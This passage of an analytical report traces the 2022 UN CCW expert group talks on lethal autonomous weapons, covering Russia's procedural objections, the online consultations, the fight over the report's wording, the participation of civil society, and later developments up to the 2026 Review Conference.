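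The New York talks also seem to have stayed more open. Digital Watch's *OEWG 2021-2025 held its second substantive session* (2022) describes an in-person session webcast on UN Web TV, and mentions no interruption when it became informal. If the broadcast did continue, the blackout in Geneva resulted from objections in the room, not simply from the talks being informal.

Digital Watch adds that diplomats reach most agreements informally and that formal meetings mainly codify them. On that view, meeting informally does little harm as long as a formal session follows. Both groups were due to meet again on 25–29 July.

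## What the dispute cost the Group's work

Russia's objections took up two of the five days in the March 2022 session, a fifth of the ten days the Group had for the year. The Group already had half as many meeting days as in 2021, when it met for 20, according to *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations* (Iwamoto, 2023), a Japanese academic survey.

The loss was larger in formal terms, because the Group did not adopt its agenda until 25 July and so had none for all five March days, half the year's allotment. The financial cost was small. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) puts the cost of the meetings at more than $300,000. If that covers all ten days, the two blocked days cost about $60,000.

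### The online consultations

Damico made up some of the time between the sessions with three rounds of informal online meetings.

| Dates in 2022 | Format | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 March | Formal, without an agenda | Russia's objections and the replies |
| 9–11 March | Informal, in person | First discussion of the proposals |
| 26–27 April | Informal, online | International law, possible prohibitions and regulations, legal reviews of new weapons |
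| 1 and 3 June | Informal, online | Human control, ethics, accountability |
| 27 and 29 June | Informal, online | Risks, ways to reduce them, good practice |
| 25–29 July | Formal | Agenda, proposals, negotiation of the report |

The accounts don't give the length of the online meetings, so the six dates may amount to much less than six full days. But the discussion was more detailed than in March, when most delegations had only given first reactions. Acheson (2022), in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, reports that in April the United Kingdom asked what about a weapon system, as opposed to its autonomous function, would automatically make it unlawful. New Zealand replied with the example of the Claymore mine. The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't ban the mine itself but allows its use only when a person detonates it on command.

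At the June talks, the United States explained that one passage of the US-led paper dealt with weapons that would be unlawful by their nature. Acheson and Pytlak (2022) report in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* that Ireland asked why such provisions couldn't be the basis for general prohibitions in a treaty. The exchange narrowed the disagreement a little, since both sides accepted that some weapons were unacceptable and differed over whether to state this in a new treaty.

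In the last round of consultations, the Netherlands announced that it now supported prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, and China said it would propose a protocol banning "unacceptable" systems. The consultations let other delegations hear about both moves before July, but probably didn't cause either, as the Dutch position followed advice from two national advisory bodies.

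The informal meetings also had limits, according to *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022). The United States was disappointed by the low energy and participation. The Philippines answered that some delegations could do only so much in an informal setting and that written proposals were a better measure of effort. New Zealand wanted to return the discussion to a formal meeting of the whole Group because positions were changing.

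None of these accounts mentions a Russian contribution. If Russian experts did not contribute, difficulty travelling cannot explain it, because they could have joined an online meeting from Moscow. Russia did submit a working paper before the July session.

In July, Richard Moyes of Article 36 partly credited the informal discussions for a more substantive debate (*Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36*, 2022). Damico's timetable also depended on that preparation, because it gave the proposals less than a day and left the rest of the week for the report. The consultations were probably an adequate substitute for two days of discussion, but they could not produce decisions, and Russia soon disputed whether any of the informal work should count.

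### The argument over the record

On the afternoon of 28 July, the Group discussed how its report should describe the year. According to Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, Russia demanded that the report say nobody had objected to holding most of the March session informally, and that the only substantive discussions of 2022 had taken place on 25 and 26 July.

Acheson calls the first demand absurd, because almost every other delegation had spent two days objecting. Russia may have had a narrow point, since none of the accounts of the March session records a formal objection to Damico's change of format. The European Union regretted the change but took part. But the sentence Russia wanted would have made the format look like a shared preference. The United States proposed explaining why the session had been informal, and Russia objected.

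Other delegations responded to the second demand by pointing out that they had discussed substance in March, in the online meetings and throughout the July session. Russia replied that informal discussions could not go into the report. Damico took the dispute into informal consultations that night, according to Human Rights Watch.

The adopted text, in the United Nations report, gave each side something:

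- **Paragraph 4** gives the dates of both sessions and of all the online meetings, which it describes as informal meetings organised by the chair.
- **Paragraph 5** records the informal format in March without a reason, and does not mention objections, either to the agenda or to the change.
- **Paragraph 14** places the discussion of agenda item 5, the item on proposals and possible measures, in the plenary meetings of 25 and 26 July.
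- **Paragraph 15** states that the Group considered "the oral and written proposals", including the working papers in Annex II. It sets no dates.

Russia got its two July dates into the report and kept out the explanation of why the March talks were informal. It did not get the report to include the claim that nobody had objected, or the word "only". Iwamoto thinks paragraph 5's reference to an informal format was probably a concession to Russia, meaning that the March discussions had no formal standing. But the format was informal, and leaving out the reason was the more important concession. Paragraph 14 is also accurate as far as it goes, because the Group could not formally discuss an agenda item before it had an agenda.

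The other delegations had more success in getting their papers on the record. Annex II of the final report lists ten, beginning with the British paper, the US-led principles, the roadmap towards a protocol and the working paper from the 23 delegations that had made a joint statement on the last day of the March session. All four became official UN documents, although the copies that Boulanin cites date from 8 August, after the Group had finished. Iwamoto notes that the draft listed the papers in the body of the report and the final version moved them to an annex. That made them less prominent, but governments can still cite them. There is no comparable record of what delegations said about them in March.

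### Observers in the room

Russia also challenged the participation of non-governmental organisations twice in July. On the morning of 28 July, Russia raised a point of order while a campaign group was arguing for a reference to human rights law. According to Iwamoto, Russia argued that Rule 49 let such groups speak but not propose changes to the text. Human Rights Watch writes that India joined Russia in trying to stop them. Several states replied that they could not remember a meeting where civil society had not been allowed to comment on a draft.

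Damico ruled that the Group's practice allowed full participation and that he could not read Russia's restriction into Rule 49. When Russia persisted, he treated its objection as an appeal against his ruling. Many states supported him, so there was no consensus to overturn the ruling, and he gave the organisation the floor.

Damico used the rules cleverly. If he had asked the meeting to approve the speaker, Russia could have refused. Because he ruled first, Russia was the one that needed everyone's agreement. His argument had more support in practice than in the 2006 wording of Rule 49.

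The second challenge came on the last evening, when the Group moved to a room without interpreters, a webcast or a recording, and Russia demanded that campaigners leave. Russia declared these late meetings "informal", according to *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022), although non-governmental organisations had attended similar ones in 2018 and 2019. At least eleven states objected, including Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Damico upheld his ruling, so campaigners saw the final negotiation, although nobody outside the room could.

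Russia had more success elsewhere. After the parties' annual meeting in November, Acheson (2022) wrote in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that Russia had repeatedly kept civil society out of informal CCW meetings that used to be open.

### What happened to Damico's draft

Damico's first draft contained much more than the Group eventually adopted. Iwamoto's account of the debate shows how its main paragraphs worked:

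- Paragraph 17 dealt with weapons that states should prohibit, including those whose effects nobody could anticipate or control.
- Paragraph 18 covered limits on other systems, such as how long, where and on what scale they could operate, and measures against bias.
- Paragraphs 19 to 21 covered human judgement, state responsibility and legal reviews of new weapons.
- Paragraph 22 set out points for later work.

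Russia considered the prohibitions premature and wanted to leave the form of human control to each state. India proposed deleting the points for later work. Some treaty supporters also wanted deletions. Chile and Mexico objected to a reference to "good faith" human judgement, which they feared could weaken accountability, and Pakistan wanted to remove the paragraph on legal reviews. But Boulanin describes the discussions as generally constructive and says many delegations welcomed Damico's search for a compromise.

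On Friday, Damico held private talks with individual delegations, including Russia. He returned at 17:15, less than an hour before the scheduled end, with a draft that no longer contained the prohibitions and regulations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022). The draft also omitted a previously agreed reference to the risks of autonomous weapons. The Group adopted the report at 22:00.

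Stop Killer Robots adds that Russia refused any further amendment, even to correct grammar. This seems slightly exaggerated, because according to the official report, the Group adopted the text "as orally amended". Iwamoto writes that all the substance of paragraphs 17 to 22 disappeared, but the final report kept the principle that states are responsible for internationally wrongful acts involving these weapons. It also listed the options that delegations had discussed, from a binding treaty to no further legal measures.

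The Group recommended that in 2023 it "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Some states took the word as a step towards negotiating a treaty, but Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that the recommendation merely repeated the existing mandate.

The Group could not agree how long to meet in 2023. Germany proposed 20 days and Russia proposed ten. Campaigners blame Russia, but Iwamoto records that in July Chile, Mexico and Pakistan also supported ten. At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were among those asking for 20 days, and the parties settled on ten.

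### Whether March caused the weak report

The lost days can't explain most of this outcome, because the disagreement was much older. In August 2018, a US State Department lawyer told the Group that it was premature to negotiate a treaty, a political declaration or even a code of conduct. Russia and a few others also opposed such steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*. By 2022 the United States was promoting voluntary good practices, but Russia still rejected any new rules. The Group had twice as many days in 2021 and still failed to agree on a substantive report, which is good evidence that more time would not have been enough.

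Russia's position was the same when its experts were present. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that, on the first day of the July talks, Russia said international humanitarian law did not need to be modernised or adapted for autonomous weapons. The next day it asked why the approach of banning some systems and regulating others should apply only to autonomous ones. This was a serious question, and its experts could have made this sort of contribution in March. In November, Russia repeated that it opposed a binding instrument.

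Time may still have mattered. Boulanin writes that Russia's procedural comments in July significantly reduced detailed discussion and eventually undermined the adoption of substantive conclusions. If the March session had been formal, Damico might have circulated a draft earlier and held his private talks before the final afternoon. That could have saved some of the less controversial material, such as the reference to risks.

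Other states also caused some of the delay in July. Article 36 complains that Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and four other states used up half a day with a proposal to call the CCW the only appropriate forum for the issue. Iwamoto describes delegations debating whether to call the CCW "the" or "an" appropriate forum, and the final report left the sentence out.

The clearest losses from the March dispute were two days of discussion, public access to three more, and a formal record of what delegations said on those three days. Without the dispute, the Group's report would probably have been somewhat fuller at most. A mandate to negotiate a treaty was unlikely in 2022 either way.

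### Leaving the CCW or staying

After the March talks, Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots saw little chance of the Group returning to formal work soon and wrote that many now considered another process inevitable. The Group did soon return to formal work, but the July result strengthened the campaign's argument for another process.

Human Rights Watch made the fullest case for moving negotiations out of the CCW. It argued that the forum lacked a common purpose, let single states block decisions, set no deadlines and threatened the participation of civil society. It wanted willing states to negotiate elsewhere and decide by vote. Its models were the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the UN, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which began in the UN General Assembly.

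These examples show that governments can write strong treaties quickly without unanimous agreement, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could influence states outside it, but it would not bind several of the governments most able to build these weapons.

That is the main reason for staying, and some states that do not oppose a treaty accept it too. At the November meeting, the EU, Germany and New Zealand, as well as Russia, called the CCW the most appropriate forum. Panama had argued in July that the Group could negotiate a treaty by consensus because each state would remain free not to ratify it. States would have that freedom, but it gives them little reason to allow a treaty that might put pressure on them later.

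Damico had asked in June whether it was better to have a good norm that few states followed or a very bad one that all of them followed. He said he was inclined to be "daring" because he thought new norms were necessary.

Iwamoto sees a deeper problem with the forum, because the CCW mainly restricts how armed forces use weapons, while many treaty supporters also want to ban developing and possessing autonomous weapons. He suggests voluntary rules as the most likely compromise, but notes that treaty supporters fear such rules would weaken the pressure on governments to agree on binding ones.

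In October 2022, Austria read a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States. The states tried to keep open both the Group's talks and the option of a separate process. Boulanin writes that they did not intend to start a separate process immediately, but that the statement showed a willingness, even among major military powers, to develop specific norms.

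### From 2023 to 2026

Article 36 had thought Brazil unlikely to want the chair again, but Damico returned as chair in 2023. At an online consultation that February, Russia called on delegations to build bridges and look for compromise. Varella (2023), in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, found this hard to reconcile with Russia's conduct in 2022. The Group agreed in 2023 to keep considering possible elements of an instrument, and later received a mandate that required no report until the 2026 Review Conference, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024).

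Procedure was still a problem in 2024, when Russia proposed limiting observers. The Group made more progress under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who developed a "rolling text" of possible rules. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025).

The Group held its last sessions under that mandate in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft text as it stood or make it stronger. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that opposition from the United States and Russia left the outcome in doubt on the final day. The Group then adopted a heavily weakened report, according to Løvold.

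The Review Conference in November, which replaced that year's annual meeting, began with another dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold writes that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In the closed-door talks that followed, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, delegates had replaced the word with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.
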